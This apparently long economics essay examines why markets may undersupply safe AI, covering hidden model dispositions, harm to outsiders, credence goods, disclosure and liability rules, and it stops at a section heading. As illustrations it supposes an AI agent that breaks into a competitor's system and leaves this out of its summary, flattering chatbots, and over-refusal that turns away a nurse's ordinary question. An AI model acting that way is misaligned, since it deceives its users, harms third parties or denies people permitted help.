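# Hidden AI Behaviour and Harm to Outsiders: Two Reasons Markets May Undersupply Safe AI

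## Two reasons a market may undersupply safe AI

A market undersupplies something when sellers don't make more of it even though people would gain more from an extra unit than it costs to make. Clean air around a factory is the textbook example, and safety in artificial intelligence may be another. A company that builds a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can spend money on making the model more careful or harder for criminals to use. But it will mostly spend where customers reward it, and customers may not reward safety for two reasons. They may be unable to tell a careful model from a careless one, or they may see the difference but not much mind because the harm falls on somebody else.

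The difference matters because solving one problem can leave the other in place. If customers can't tell how a model behaves, a test result they trust may be enough, and a company with a good model would have reason to pay for the test. But when customers already know that a model harms outsiders and don't mind, the test gives them no new information, so somebody has to make the company or the user pay for the harm, or ban the behaviour.

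An AI system's *disposition* is how it tends to behave across situations, including ones its buyer has not tried. The *buyer* is the person or organisation that chooses the system and pays for it, or uses it free of charge. An *outsider* is someone who is neither seller nor buyer but whom the system can harm, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger feeds to an image generator. The first reason a market may undersupply safe AI is an *information problem*, in which buyers would pay for the safer disposition but cannot tell which system has it. The second is an *externality problem*, in which buyers can tell which system is safer but will not pay enough for safety because they do not bear the harm. (Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction an "externality".) Both problems can arise in the same product, and some of the most worrying AI risks seem to involve both.

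Who counts as an outsider depends on who bought the AI. If a patient buys access to a chatbot and it gives a wrong answer about a rash, the buyer bears the harm. If a hospital licenses the same model and a doctor passes on the same answer, the patient is an outsider to the sale, though the hospital is also harmed if the patient sues or goes elsewhere.

### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer finds out about them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated "search qualities", which a consumer can determine by inspection before buying, from "experience qualities", which come out only in use. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence attributes* in 1973, as Dulleck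 and Kerschbamer (2006) recount in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. The buyer cannot judge these even after using the product. One tin of tuna can have all three kinds of quality. The shopper reads the weight on the label, tastes the fish when eating it, and never learns whether the nets also killed dolphins.

The example of dolphin-safe tuna comes from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), who point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use "credence" in two senses. In the first, the customer cannot judge what he needed. His car runs again after a repair, but he can't tell whether it needed the new part. In the second, he knows what he wants but cannot see whether he got it, as with the tuna. AI products raise both difficulties. Someone who asks a model to review a contract usually lacks the training to know whether the review caught the clause that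 mattered. Someone who wants a model that never leaks private data cannot see how it handles everyone else's data.

Sellers who know more than their customers sometimes exploit it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a field experiment in which a patient whose teeth needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines the same problem among companies that sell access to language models. It finds a systematic weakness in how they charge and a significant incentive to exploit it, in a market that increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose. This finding concerns billing, not safety, but buyers are in much the same position when it comes to safety.

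Where does a disposition fall in this scheme? Some of it is an experience quality, or even a search quality when there is a free trial. An hour with a chatbot is enough to learn its tone and which ordinary requests it turns down. The trouble is with behaviour that is rare, or that only shows up in circumstances the buyer hasn't met. Suppose, for illustration, that a system does something harmful in one session out of 10,000. A buyer who runs 100 sessions has about a 1% chance of ever seeing it. If 10,000 buyers each run 100 sessions, the harmful behaviour occurs about 100 times, and still nearly all of them would honestly report that the product works fine. The seller, who can look across the whole million sessions, is far better placed to notice. (It may not have noticed either. An information problem in the strict sense needs somebody who knows, or who could find out at a bearable cost.)

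The standard examples of credence attributes also help explain why people confuse the two problems. Dulleck and colleagues list dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. In both cases, the shopper cannot see the quality, and others bear most of the harm when it is missing. A shopper who buys the cheaper tuna may be uninformed or may not care about dolphins, and we cannot tell which from the purchase alone.

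### Four combinations

Whether the buyer can see a disposition is separate from whether the buyer bears the harm, so there are four combinations, each with an AI example.

| | The buyer bears the harm | Outsiders bear the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer can see the disposition** | A chatbot refuses harmless requests and annoys its user | An image generator openly makes sexual images of real people |
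| **The buyer cannot see the disposition** | A chatbot gives advice containing errors that the user cannot spot | An agent has a hidden tendency to attack third parties' computer systems |

Needless refusals are easy for a market to correct. Users notice them, lose time, and complain or switch to a rival, so the seller has good reason to fix them. But a refusal that protects an outsider can feel the same to the user as one that protects nobody, so commercial pressure to remove needless refusals pushes sellers to remove protective ones too. People also do not always choose what is good for them, even when they can see it. A user may prefer a chatbot that flatters him and make worse decisions as a result. Economists call harm that people do to themselves in this way an *internality*, and neither better information nor payment for harm to outsiders would obviously fix it.

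Errors in advice are part of the information problem. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the cost of false outputs into what users spend on checking answers before relying on them and what they spend on repairing decisions afterwards. The paper classes these costs as "potential externalities", but when they fall on the people who chose the system, they are costs to buyers, who would pay to avoid them if they knew how. Hidden quality can also lead people to underuse good systems. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who could not see which AI systems were good relied on AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when they were rare.

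The buyer of the image generator knows what it will make, and some buyers want it for that reason. This is *misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, and the person in the picture has no say in the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses non-consensual intimate images as its example of a market failure, because victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

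The last cell concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for instance by browsing the web and running programs. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The example raises the questions of which methods the agent may use and how the user would find out which ones it used. An agent that broke into a competitor's system might deliver the money with a summary that left out the break-in, and the user would be satisfied. Kolt treats this gap in knowledge as one of several distinct problems with agents, alongside how much discretion they have and to whom they are loyal. This gap between the user and the agent adds to the one between the buyer and the company that made the agent.

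The victim of such an agent also lacks information about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a firm dealing with somebody else's agent cannot observe whether that agent is well governed, which limits the firm's ability to protect itself by staying away. The paper likens markets with unobservable quality to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. It concludes that where the externality is large and the lack of information is severe, disclosure alone will not restore the incentive to be careful, and liability rules must do so. The paper is right about disclosure but somewhat too hasty about liability, for reasons illustrated with the numbers below.

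### Direct and social alignment

AI researchers already have a distinction that looks close to this one. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) separate two meanings of "alignment", the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals we want them to. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it imposes externalities on others. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

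Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with a developer named Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He finds out that the model is making users much more politically polarised, and he changes nothing. The system did what Mark asked, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit then count the same outcome as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. The two versions differ only in how much Mark cares about other people. Korinek and Balwit conclude that if operators were perfectly altruistic (and right about what society wants), solving direct alignment would solve social alignment too.

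Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment concerns whose interests count, and therefore who suffers when things go wrong, rather than what anyone can see. In the table's two examples where the buyer bears the harm, needless refusals and undetected errors, the system fails the person using it, so both are failures of direct alignment. Yet the user spots the refusals within minutes and may never spot the errors. In the examples where outsiders bear the harm, both systems fail at social alignment, but the image generator's failure is visible and the attacking agent's is hidden. (The agent also fails at direct alignment if its user never wanted an attack.) The distinction therefore roughly separates the table's columns, but not its rows.

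Part of the reason is that they use the word "operator" for the entity that creates, operates and controls a system, while noting that in principle a different party could do each of these. Treating seller and buyer as one party leaves no separate customer from whom the seller could withhold information, so the definitions omit the information problem.

When Korinek and Balwit turn to practice, they do consider whether harm is visible. They write that we must know what a system does to others before we can judge its social alignment, and that an operator may be unaware of the harm and have too little incentive to look for it. They propose impact assessments for AI, modelled on those that governments require before building a highway or an airport. An assessment would help the dismayed Mark, who would have changed course had he known, but it would not change the behaviour of the Mark who did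 know. For him, they turn to social norms and to law, including prohibitions, taxes, and a right for victims to sue.

### A worked example

We can illustrate both problems with one set of invented numbers. Suppose safe behaviour costs c = $10 per user, whether in engineering or in popular features that the seller has to drop, and prevents h = $30 of expected harm. Then it is worth having, because society as a whole is $20 better off per user. If it cost $40, it would not be worth having, and its absence would not count as undersupply. Korinek and Balwit likewise say that society need not reduce every externality to zero.

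Whether safe behaviour sells depends on three other quantities, each running from 0 to 1:

- v is how far buyers can tell the safer system from the less safe one.
- b is the share of the harm that buyers bear themselves.
- a is their concern for others, where 0 means none and 1 means that they mind a dollar of harm to a stranger as much as a dollar of harm to themselves.

A buyer who sees everything counts his own part of the harm, b·h, in full. He counts the rest, (1 − b)·h, at the discount a. Buyers only pay for a difference they can tell, so v multiplies the whole sum. Safe behaviour sells when

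v·h·(b + a(1 − b)) ≥ c

The left side is the extra amount buyers will pay for the safer system, and the right side is what it costs to provide. The four combinations below use a = 0.1, which means buyers weigh harm to strangers a tenth as much as harm to themselves.

| Case | v | b | Extra amount buyers will pay | Does safe behaviour sell at a cost of $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and buyer-borne | 1 | 1 | $30 | Yes |
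| Hidden and buyer-borne | 0 | 1 | $0 | No |
| Seen and external | 1 | 0 | $3 | No |
| Hidden and external | 0 | 0 | $0 | No |

In the seen and buyer-borne case, the market needs no help. In the hidden and buyer-borne case, buyers care a great deal about safe behaviour but pay nothing for it, because they have no reason to believe one seller's promise over another's. Suppose an independent body issues a certificate that buyers trust, at a cost of $5 per user. The cost of safe behaviour rises to $15, but v goes from 0 to 1 and buyers will pay $30, so safe behaviour sells without anyone compelling the seller. The certificate could cost up to $20 per user before the sale fell through. This works only if the certificate is credible, which is a demanding condition for AI dispositions. If no test can reveal how a system behaves in rare circumstances, v stays near 0 even with a certificate.

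In the seen and external case, the cost and the harm are the same, but a certificate doesn't help, because buyers already know which system is safer (v was 1 from the start). They will pay $3 more for the safer system out of mild concern for strangers, and the certificate only raises its added cost from $10 to $15. A rule that makes the seller pay for the $30 of harm would change the outcome, because the seller would then spend $10 to avoid paying $30, whether or not its customers care. Greater concern among buyers would also work, but a would have to more than triple, from a tenth to a third.

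When the disposition is hidden and outsiders bear the harm, each of these remedies fails by itself. A $5 certificate shows buyers which system is safer, but they offer only $3 towards a cost of $15. If the seller is made liable instead, the result depends on how often victims can hold it to account. An outsider whose system is attacked may not know that an AI agent did it, or whose agent it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more generally that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace back to their source. If victims succeed in one case out of five, the seller expects to pay a fifth of $30, which is $6, and this is less than the $10 it would spend on safety. Victims would have to succeed in at least one case out of three for liability to give the seller a reason to invest in safety.

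Suppose that an audit, again at $5 per user, keeps records of what the agent did, so that victims can prove their claims in three cases out of five. The seller now expects to pay $18 if it neglects safety, against $15 for safe behaviour and the audit together, so it narrowly chooses safety. Because the audit adds to the cost, enforcement has to reach one case in two to change the seller's choice. Raising it from one in five to two in five would not be enough. The comparison also assumes that the audit is compulsory, since a seller with a choice would rather face the expected $6 in claims than pay for evidence against itself. The audit costs the same as the certificate that failed, and might involve much of the same inspection, but it works because courts can use its findings. Showing those findings to buyers would add at most the $3 they were already willing to pay.

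The same arithmetic applies to a seller that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. If the victims win every case but the company can pay for only a fifth of the harm before it goes bankrupt, its expected bill is again $6, and better evidence would not raise it. Lawyers and economists call such a seller *judgment-proof*, and liability does not fully deter it.

Real products seldom fall in a corner of the table, and v and b multiply each other, so the two problems compound. If buyers bear all of the harm but can tell only half of the difference, they will pay $15, and safe behaviour sells. If they can tell all of the difference but bear only half of the harm, they will pay $16.50, and it still sells. If they can tell only half of the difference and bear only half of the harm, they will pay $8.25, which is less than the $10 cost. In this case, unlike in the corners, either remedy is enough.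 A perfect certificate raises what buyers will pay to $16.50, against a cost of $15. Fully enforced liability for the outsiders' half of the harm makes the seller liable for $15, which is more than the $10 that safety costs.

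## What economic theory says about hidden risks and harm to outsiders

Economists began with a case in which neither problem arises, because the buyer knows the risk and bears all of the harm. They usually credit the main result to Koichi Hamada, who in 1976 analysed products that injure their buyers. In a competitive market with informed buyers, makers choose the right amount of safety whether or not the law makes them pay for injuries. A maker that must compensate injured customers adds the expected compensation to its price. If the law doesn't require compensation, customers will pay less for the product by the same amount. Either way, the maker gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

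Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, describes a product that costs $10 to make and causes its user $9 of expected harm. The maker can spend another $2 on care, which cuts the expected harm to $3. If the law never makes the maker pay for the harm, a careless maker can charge $10, but customers who expect $9 of harm treat the full price as $19. A careful maker charges $12, and its customers face a full price of $15, so the careless maker loses all its business. Of five possible customers, who value the product at $40, $20, $17, $13 and $11, the three who value it at more than $15 buy it. Society gains $32, which is the $77 of value to these buyers less $45 in production costs and expected harm.

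According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010), this result holds only if buyers can observe how much care the maker took, and the maker knows no more about the danger than they do and learns nothing privately after the sale. The harm must also fall on the buyers. Under these conditions, liability adds legal costs without improving anything. A monopolist sells fewer units than competing firms would but takes just as much care with each, so having only a few AI companies is not by itself a reason to expect unsafe AI.

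In Daughety and Reinganum's analysis, buyer and seller can be equally ignorant of the true risk, and the market will still supply the safety that makes sense given what they both believe. So a novel AI system with poorly understood dangers creates an information problem only when the company knows more than its customers, or when customers misjudge what they see.

### Buyers who misjudge the danger

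Michael Spence studied buyers who misjudge a product's risk in 1977. *Products Liability When Consumers Vary in Their Susceptibility to Harm* (Miceli, Segerson and Wang, 2013) gives a compact version of the result. A maker spends x per unit on safety, and an accident happens with probability π(x) and does harm h. Buyers can see x, but they think the probability of an accident is λπ(x). If λ is 1 they are right, and if λ is 0 they think the product is harmless.

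The best level of safety spending, x, minimises x + π(x)·h, the cost of safety plus the expected harm. Without liability, sellers compete to offer what looks best to buyers, so they instead minimise x + λπ(x)·h, where λ is the share of the expected harm that buyers take into account. When λ is below 1, the market therefore supplies the level of safety that would be best for a less dangerous product.

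Suppose that spending x dollars on safety leaves 100/x dollars of expected harm. The best choice is to spend $10, which leaves $10 of expected harm, for a total of $20. If buyers perceive only a quarter of the risk, they will want the maker to spend $5. The expected harm is then $20 and the total is $25, though buyers believe the total is $10. They also buy too much, because someone who gets $15 of benefit after other costs will still buy, even though safety spending and expected harm total $25.

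Strict liability, under which the maker pays for the harm no matter how careful it was, corrects both mistakes. The maker bears the true risk, so it spends $10 on safety and adds the full $20 to its price. Buyers don't need to know about the danger, because the price already includes it. This result, from Spence, shows that liability can solve an information problem as well as an externality problem, if injured buyers can prove their losses.

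Strict liability, under which the maker pays for every injury, has a drawback when some buyers are more vulnerable than others and know it. Miceli and colleagues give the example of people with food allergies, who ought to avoid products that are fine for everyone else. Strict liability gives them less reason to stay away, and a careful maker has to charge every buyer for the average injury. Something similar could happen with a chatbot that reviews contracts, since a lawyer will catch errors that a layman misses. Miceli and colleagues find that strict liability works best when buyers perceive the risk very inaccurately. Negligence, under which the maker pays only if it fell short of a standard of care, works better when buyers perceive the risk fairly accurately.

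Spence's buyers can at least see what the maker did, but Shavell considers customers who can't tell one firm's risk from another's. No firm then gains by taking care, so in his example every firm sells the $10 version that causes $9 of harm. If customers correctly guess that products of this kind are dangerous, they face a full price of $19, only two of the five buy, and the social gain falls from $32 to $22. If they think the product is harmless, all five buy and the gain falls to $6. Shavell sees no general reason to expect underestimates rather than overestimates. People may exaggerate vivid dangers such as plane crashes and overlook ones that look harmless, and presumably they make both mistakes with AI.

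### Lemons, and why good sellers might speak up

Hidden quality can do even more damage when buyers reason correctly. In the used-car market that Akerlof analysed, owners know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Put in dollars, his example has cars worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers, so every car should be sold. At a price of $2,000, all the owners would sell, but the average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would pay $2,000. At $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only $1,125 to a buyer. The price has to fall again, more owners of good cars withdraw, and this continues until nothing sells.

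Used-car owners in Akerlof's model cannot change the quality of their cars, but an AI company chooses how safe to make its product. Hidden quality therefore gives the company a reason to spend less on safety rather than leave the market. Suppose 100 companies of equal size sell models that customers cannot tell apart, and customers pay according to the models' average safety. A company that prevents $30 of harm per user raises the average by 30 cents, which is all it earns back per user.

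In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that good sellers should prove they are good if proof is free and reliable. Imagine four sellers whose products cause expected harm of $0, $10, $20 and $30 to each buyer. If none of them publishes proof, buyers assume the average, $15. The seller at $0 can then raise its price by $15 by publishing, so it does. Buyers now assume $20 for the other three, so the seller at $10 publishes and gains $10. That leaves an average of $25, so the seller at $20 publishes too. The last seller gains nothing by publishing, because buyers can already infer that its expected harm is $30. Economists call this process *unravelling*. If it worked in practice, hidden risk would need no government remedy.

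Full disclosure breaks down fairly easily. If disclosure costs $8 per user, the sellers at $0 and $10 still publish, but the seller at $20 would gain only $5 by publishing and stays silent. Buyers then know that silent sellers are worse than average but can't tell them apart. If claims are easy to make and hard to check, the seller at $30 can also announce that its product is harmless, so buyers can't rely on any announcement.

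Warranties don't reliably solve this problem, although a seller who promises to pay for defects has a reason to avoid them. Daughety and Reinganum point out that when consumers cannot see how much care a seller takes and courts cannot verify it, no contract can make payment depend on that care. A seller could still promise to pay for the harm itself, but the customer would have to know that the harm happened and that the product caused it, and someone relying on a subtly wrong contract review doesn't know that.

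Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence damages a seller much less if the seller might not have tested its product. Suppose there are eight sellers, two at each level of harm ($0, $10, $20 and $30), and one of each pair has tested its product. The tested sellers at $0 and $10 publish their results. The tested sellers at $20 and $30 stay silent, as do the four untested sellers, so buyers assume that a silent seller does about $18 of harm on average. A seller that knows its product does $30 of harm is therefore treated as though it did about $18, even though publishing is free and nobody can lie. This seems to describe AI well, since people outside a company often cannot tell which tests it has run.

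A company may also discover a dangerous tendency in a model only after millions of people have used it. If the model were a one-time purchase, the company would already have the money. But AI subscriptions come up for renewal every month, so the company has as much reason to withhold bad news as to announce good news.

Finally, voluntary disclosure depends on buyers caring about the harm. If the harm fell on outsiders and buyers gave it a tenth of the weight, disclosure would be worth $1.50 to the best seller instead of $15, so that seller would not spend $8 on it. An externality can therefore discourage sellers from disclosing a risk, which makes it even harder for victims or regulators to find out about it.

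Sellers whose products are safer than average have appropriate incentives to tell customers about dangers when tests are credible and customers are the ones at risk. Shavell takes it as clear that firms lack such incentives, which is too strong as a general claim. His claim is closer to the truth for an AI system's rare behaviour, which is hard to test reliably.

### Informed buyers, injured outsiders

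In a variant of Shavell's $10 product example, customers understand the product perfectly, but the harm falls on passers-by. Without liability, customers with no concern for strangers won't pay $2 for care. All five buy the careless version, and the social gain is $6. Prices, sales and the social gain are the same as when customers bore the harm and thought there wasn't any, but telling customers the truth would help only in that earlier case.

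Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, give the standard model of this situation. They assume that buyers observe the safety of every product perfectly. Their examples include guns, lawnmowers that fling stones at neighbours, and cars that hit pedestrians, and the harm can be accidental or deliberate.

Many identical makers compete to sell a product. The maker spends x per unit on safety, and the user spends y on precautions. For a gun, x might cover a lock and y the effort of storing it properly. The product injures an outsider with probability π(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more, and an injury does damage d. The user has assets of w, which may be less than d, while the maker can always pay for the damage. Social welfare is the benefit users get from the product, minus the expected damage and the costs x and y.

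The law decides how much the user pays after an injury, say r, and how much the maker pays, say m. A competitive maker charges a price that just covers its costs:

price = x + π(x, y)·m

The user keeps buying until the value of one more unit equals everything that unit costs him:

value of last unit = price + y + π(x, y)·r

Substituting the price into the second line gives

value of last unit = x + y + π(x, y)·(r + m)

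The social cost of a unit is x + y + π(x, y)·d. If r and m add up to d, the user faces this full cost however the law divides d between them. But he considers only r when choosing his own precautions, because his care can't change the price he has already paid. The division therefore affects how careful he is but not how much he buys.

Hay and Spier show in Proposition 1 that when users can pay for all the damage they do, making the user alone liable achieves the best possible outcome. The user takes proper care, demands a properly safe product, and buys the right number. Liability makes the user pay for the outsider's injury, so the situation is the same as Hamada's, in which informed buyers bear the harm.

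Most people couldn't pay for the worst harm they could do, which makes them "judgment-proof". Shavell formalised the theory in 1986. Someone with $50,000 who might do $1 million of damage has only $50,000 to lose, so he takes only the precautions that would suit a $50,000 accident. He also wants a less safe product and uses it too much. Hay and Spier note that much the same happens when users are rich but victims can rarely hold them responsible. An anonymous fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages may be in that position even if he is rich.

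Proposition 2 gives the remedy when all users have the same limited assets. The user should pay as much as he can, and the maker should pay the rest. Hay and Spier call this *residual-manufacturer liability*. If the $1 million accident has a one in 100,000 chance of happening, the expected damage is $10 per unit, of which the user expects to pay 50 cents and the maker $9.50. The maker now gains from any design change that costs less than the harm it prevents, and the price reflects the product's expected harm to other people. The outcome still falls short of the ideal, because the user stands to lose only his $50,000 and so takes too little care, but no other strict liability rule can do better.

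This is the strongest theoretical argument for making AI developers pay for harm that their customers do to outsiders. Hay and Spier acknowledge that it leaves out legal costs and assumes that victims always collect compensation. It also assumes that users are alike, and Hay and Spier show that the conclusion can change when users differ.

### How charging the maker can backfire

To isolate the effect of price, Hay and Spier now suppose that neither makers nor users can do anything about safety, and that users have no assets. Some users are harmful and some are safe, and makers cannot tell them apart, so everyone pays the same price. Let H(p) be the number of units that harmful users buy at price p, and L(p) the number that safe users buy. Each unit does expected harm K in the hands of a harmful user and a smaller amount k in the hands of a safe one. Production costs nothing in this version.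 In somewhat simpler notation than theirs, their equation 7 gives the price under residual liability:

p = [K·H(p) + k·L(p)] / [H(p) + L(p)]

This is the average harm. The maker pays for all of it and spreads the cost over every unit sold. But the best single price, in equation 6, depends on who stops buying when the price goes up:

p\* = [K·H′(p\*) + k·L′(p\*)] / [H′(p\*) + L′(p\*)]

Here H′ and L′ are the rates at which the two groups' purchases change with the price, so p\* is the *marginal* harm, the harm done by the units that people would not buy if the price were slightly higher.

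Average and marginal harm can differ widely. Suppose ten of 100 buyers do $300 of harm each, so the average is $30. If a price rise drives away 20 buyers and only one of them is harmful, it prevents $300 of harm, or $15 for each buyer who leaves, and residual liability charges about twice what it should. If six of the 20 are harmful, the rise prevents $90 of harm for each buyer who leaves, and residual liability charges too little.

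More generally, residual liability leaves sales too high if harmful users are more sensitive to price than safe ones, and too low if they are less sensitive (Proposition 3). The alternative is to make only the user liable, which here means that nobody pays, since users have no assets. Residual liability is better than this when harmful users are more price-sensitive, because it moves the price toward the ideal without reaching it. When they are less price-sensitive, it moves the price past the ideal, and the result may be better or worse than under user-only liability (Proposition 4).

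Their numerical example shows that making the maker liable can eliminate almost all of a product's social value without reducing the harm to outsiders. The product costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 people, 99 do no harm with it and value it at $12.99, while one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. The harmless users gain $2.99 each and the harmful user gains one cent after paying for the harm, for a total social gain of $296.02. If the maker is liable instead, the price must rise to $13 to cover the average harm of $3. That is one cent more than the harmless users will pay, so they stop buying. The maker then has to charge the harmful user $310 to cover the full $300 of harm, and he still buys, which leaves a social gain of one cent.

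Hay and Spier chose these numbers to make the point vivid. The harmless users stop buying because the $13 price is one cent more than the product is worth to them. If they had valued it at $15, they would have kept buying and nothing would have been lost. The example also counts the harmful user's gain from his harmful use as a social benefit, which Hay and Spier call debatable when the user is a criminal. If we give that gain no weight, selling to him costs society $310, more than the $296.01 that the other 99 users gain, and it would be better not to sell the product at all.

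Hay and Spier do not discuss AI, so applying their result to its misuse is an inference. Harmful users may care less about price than harmless ones. Someone who makes thousands of dollars a month from fraud will not cancel a subscription because it went from $20 to $40, but a student might. If developers had to pay for all the fraud committed with their models and passed on the cost, they could lose the students and keep the fraudsters. Liability could also drive away harmless users without raising prices. A developer worried about it may make its model refuse anything that sounds like dangerous biology, which could deter a nurse with an ordinary question more than a determined attacker who is willing to keep rephrasing.

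But AI may differ from guns in two ways that weaken the argument. First, Hay and Spier assume that makers cannot distinguish users or control what happens after the sale. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for suspicious use, close accounts, and ask for identification before it offers risky capabilities. Liability gives it a reason to take these steps, which act against harmful users without raising the price for everyone. Second, the backfire result rests on the assumption that nobody can make the product safer. AI developers often can, and giving them a reason to do so is the main benefit of making them pay for harm. The gun comparison fits better when a company releases a model for anyone to download and run, because it then gives up most of its control over who uses the model and how.

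Freely available AI models also complicate price sensitivity. A fraudster who can switch to a free model that works nearly as well will quickly leave an expensive one, which makes him the price-sensitive customer for whom Proposition 4 favours residual liability. But he will go on committing fraud with the free model, whereas in Hay and Spier's economic model a harmful user who leaves the market stops doing harm. Liability that reached only some AI companies would therefore reduce harm less than their equations imply.

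Differences in users' wealth cause another distortion. Hay and Spier consider a market in which some users can pay for all the harm they cause and others can pay for none. Under residual liability, a solvent user who bought the ordinary product would pay for harm twice, once through a price that covers insolvent users' accidents and again when his own victim sued him. Makers therefore offer solvent users a different version, so safe that only someone who fears a lawsuit would want it. Some of that extra safety costs more than it is worth. Whether residual liability is still worth having depends on how many users are insolvent. There is a decent case that it is worth having for AI, because many users could not pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack.

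### Customers and strangers

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue for cutting back product liability law, and doubt that makers of many widely sold products should be liable to their own customers at all. Bad publicity reduces these makers' sales, regulators watch them, and lawsuits use more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. But Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are outsiders, whom they call strangers.

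They give two reasons. The first is that a firm expects to lose sales if it injures its customers, but not if it injures other people. A pizza parlour that gives its diners food poisoning will lose business, whereas one whose delivery vans hit pedestrians probably won't. (They add that Exxon's revenue rose in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, though a single quarter's revenue can rise for many reasons.) The second is that customers who know about the pedestrians may keep buying anyway, so they will buy the right amount only if the price includes the cost of the accidents. Customers who know about the food poisoning will avoid the pizza at any given price, so liability need not raise the price to deter them.

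Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reject the argument for abolishing customers' claims. They point out that a danger takes time to become widely known, and a defective product may do a great deal of damage before customers turn against it. They also note that keeping liability towards bystanders presupposes that liability makes firms safer. Polinsky and Shavell could reply that they only doubt whether liability adds much where markets and regulators already push firms towards safety. The delay still weakens their case, especially for a disposition that buyers can hardly observe.

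Daughety and Reinganum report that Goldberg and Zipursky also object that it may be very hard to separate customers from third parties. Someone who smokes at home exposes the rest of the family, and it isn't obvious whether a non-smoking spouse counts as a third party. AI will produce many such cases, including patients whose hospital licenses a model and a child who gets the wrong dose after a parent, the buyer, asks a chatbot about the child's fever.

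The objection is strong against a legal rule that gives strangers a claim and customers none, because courts would have to decide whether to treat the spouse and the child as strangers or customers. It is weaker against the economic reasoning, which allows buyers to take account of harm to others to different degrees. A parent cares about a child's health at least as much as his own, so he will pay for a chatbot that protects the child if he can recognise one. A hospital bears part of the harm to its patients if they sue or go elsewhere. Both buyers therefore have a reason to consider some of the harm to people outside the sale. Buyers have far less reason to consider harm to a stranger whom a fraudster targets with the same software.

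### When the buyer is also a potential victim

In a global catastrophe, the distinction between customers and outsiders seems to disappear. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic, its buyers could fall ill like everyone else. One might therefore expect them to demand safety for their own sake, as they do with brakes and medicines.

Even buyers who fully understood the danger would have almost no selfish reason to pay for a safer model. Suppose one purchase adds $30 of expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The buyer's own share is about 0.4 millionths of a cent. If he were a thousand times as exposed as the average person, his share would still be less than a thousandth of a cent, so a selfish buyer would turn down a safer model that cost a cent extra.

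The $30 of expected harm can come from a tiny probability of an enormous loss. If a disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output, a purchase that raised its probability by three in ten trillion would add $30 of expected harm. No buyer would notice such a small risk. But if all 8 billion people bought the system and the risks simply added up, the probability would rise by about 0.24%, and each person would face $30 of expected harm from all the purchases combined. If safety cost $10 per purchase, each person would be $20 better off if everyone chose the safe version. But a person deciding alone would spend $10 to reduce their own expected harm by a fraction of a cent.

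An agreement among buyers would solve this only if nearly everyone were a buyer. If a billion people bought the system, their purchases would create $30 billion of expected harm, but most of it would fall on the 7 billion people who didn't buy it. Each buyer's share would be $3.75. Even if the buyers fully understood the danger, they could still vote against spending $10 each on safety if they thought only of themselves. A government that counted the harm to all of its 1.4 billion citizens but ignored foreigners would value the safer version at only $5.25 per purchase.

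Nearly all of what a buyer would pay therefore comes from concern for others. If he gives others' interests a weight of a tenth, as earlier, he would pay $3. This is nearly a billion times what he would pay out of self-interest alone, but still less than the $10 cost.

Residual-manufacturer liability is not a reliable solution here either. Hay and Spier's basic result holds when the product harms its users as well as outsiders, but it assumes that the maker can pay for all the harm, and no company could pay for harm on this scale. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused $100 trillion of damage could pay at most 1% of it. The developer would be judgment-proof, its expected liability would be 30 cents per purchase rather than $30, and there would be nobody further up the supply chain to pay the rest.

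## Models and arguments about AI companies' incentives

Economists developed most of this theory for products such as cars and guns, and people who write about AI have borrowed from it selectively. Some blame the market's failure on AI behaviour that buyers cannot see, and others on harm to outsiders. Competition between AI companies is a third explanation, but it depends on the first two.

### What writers on AI think goes wrong

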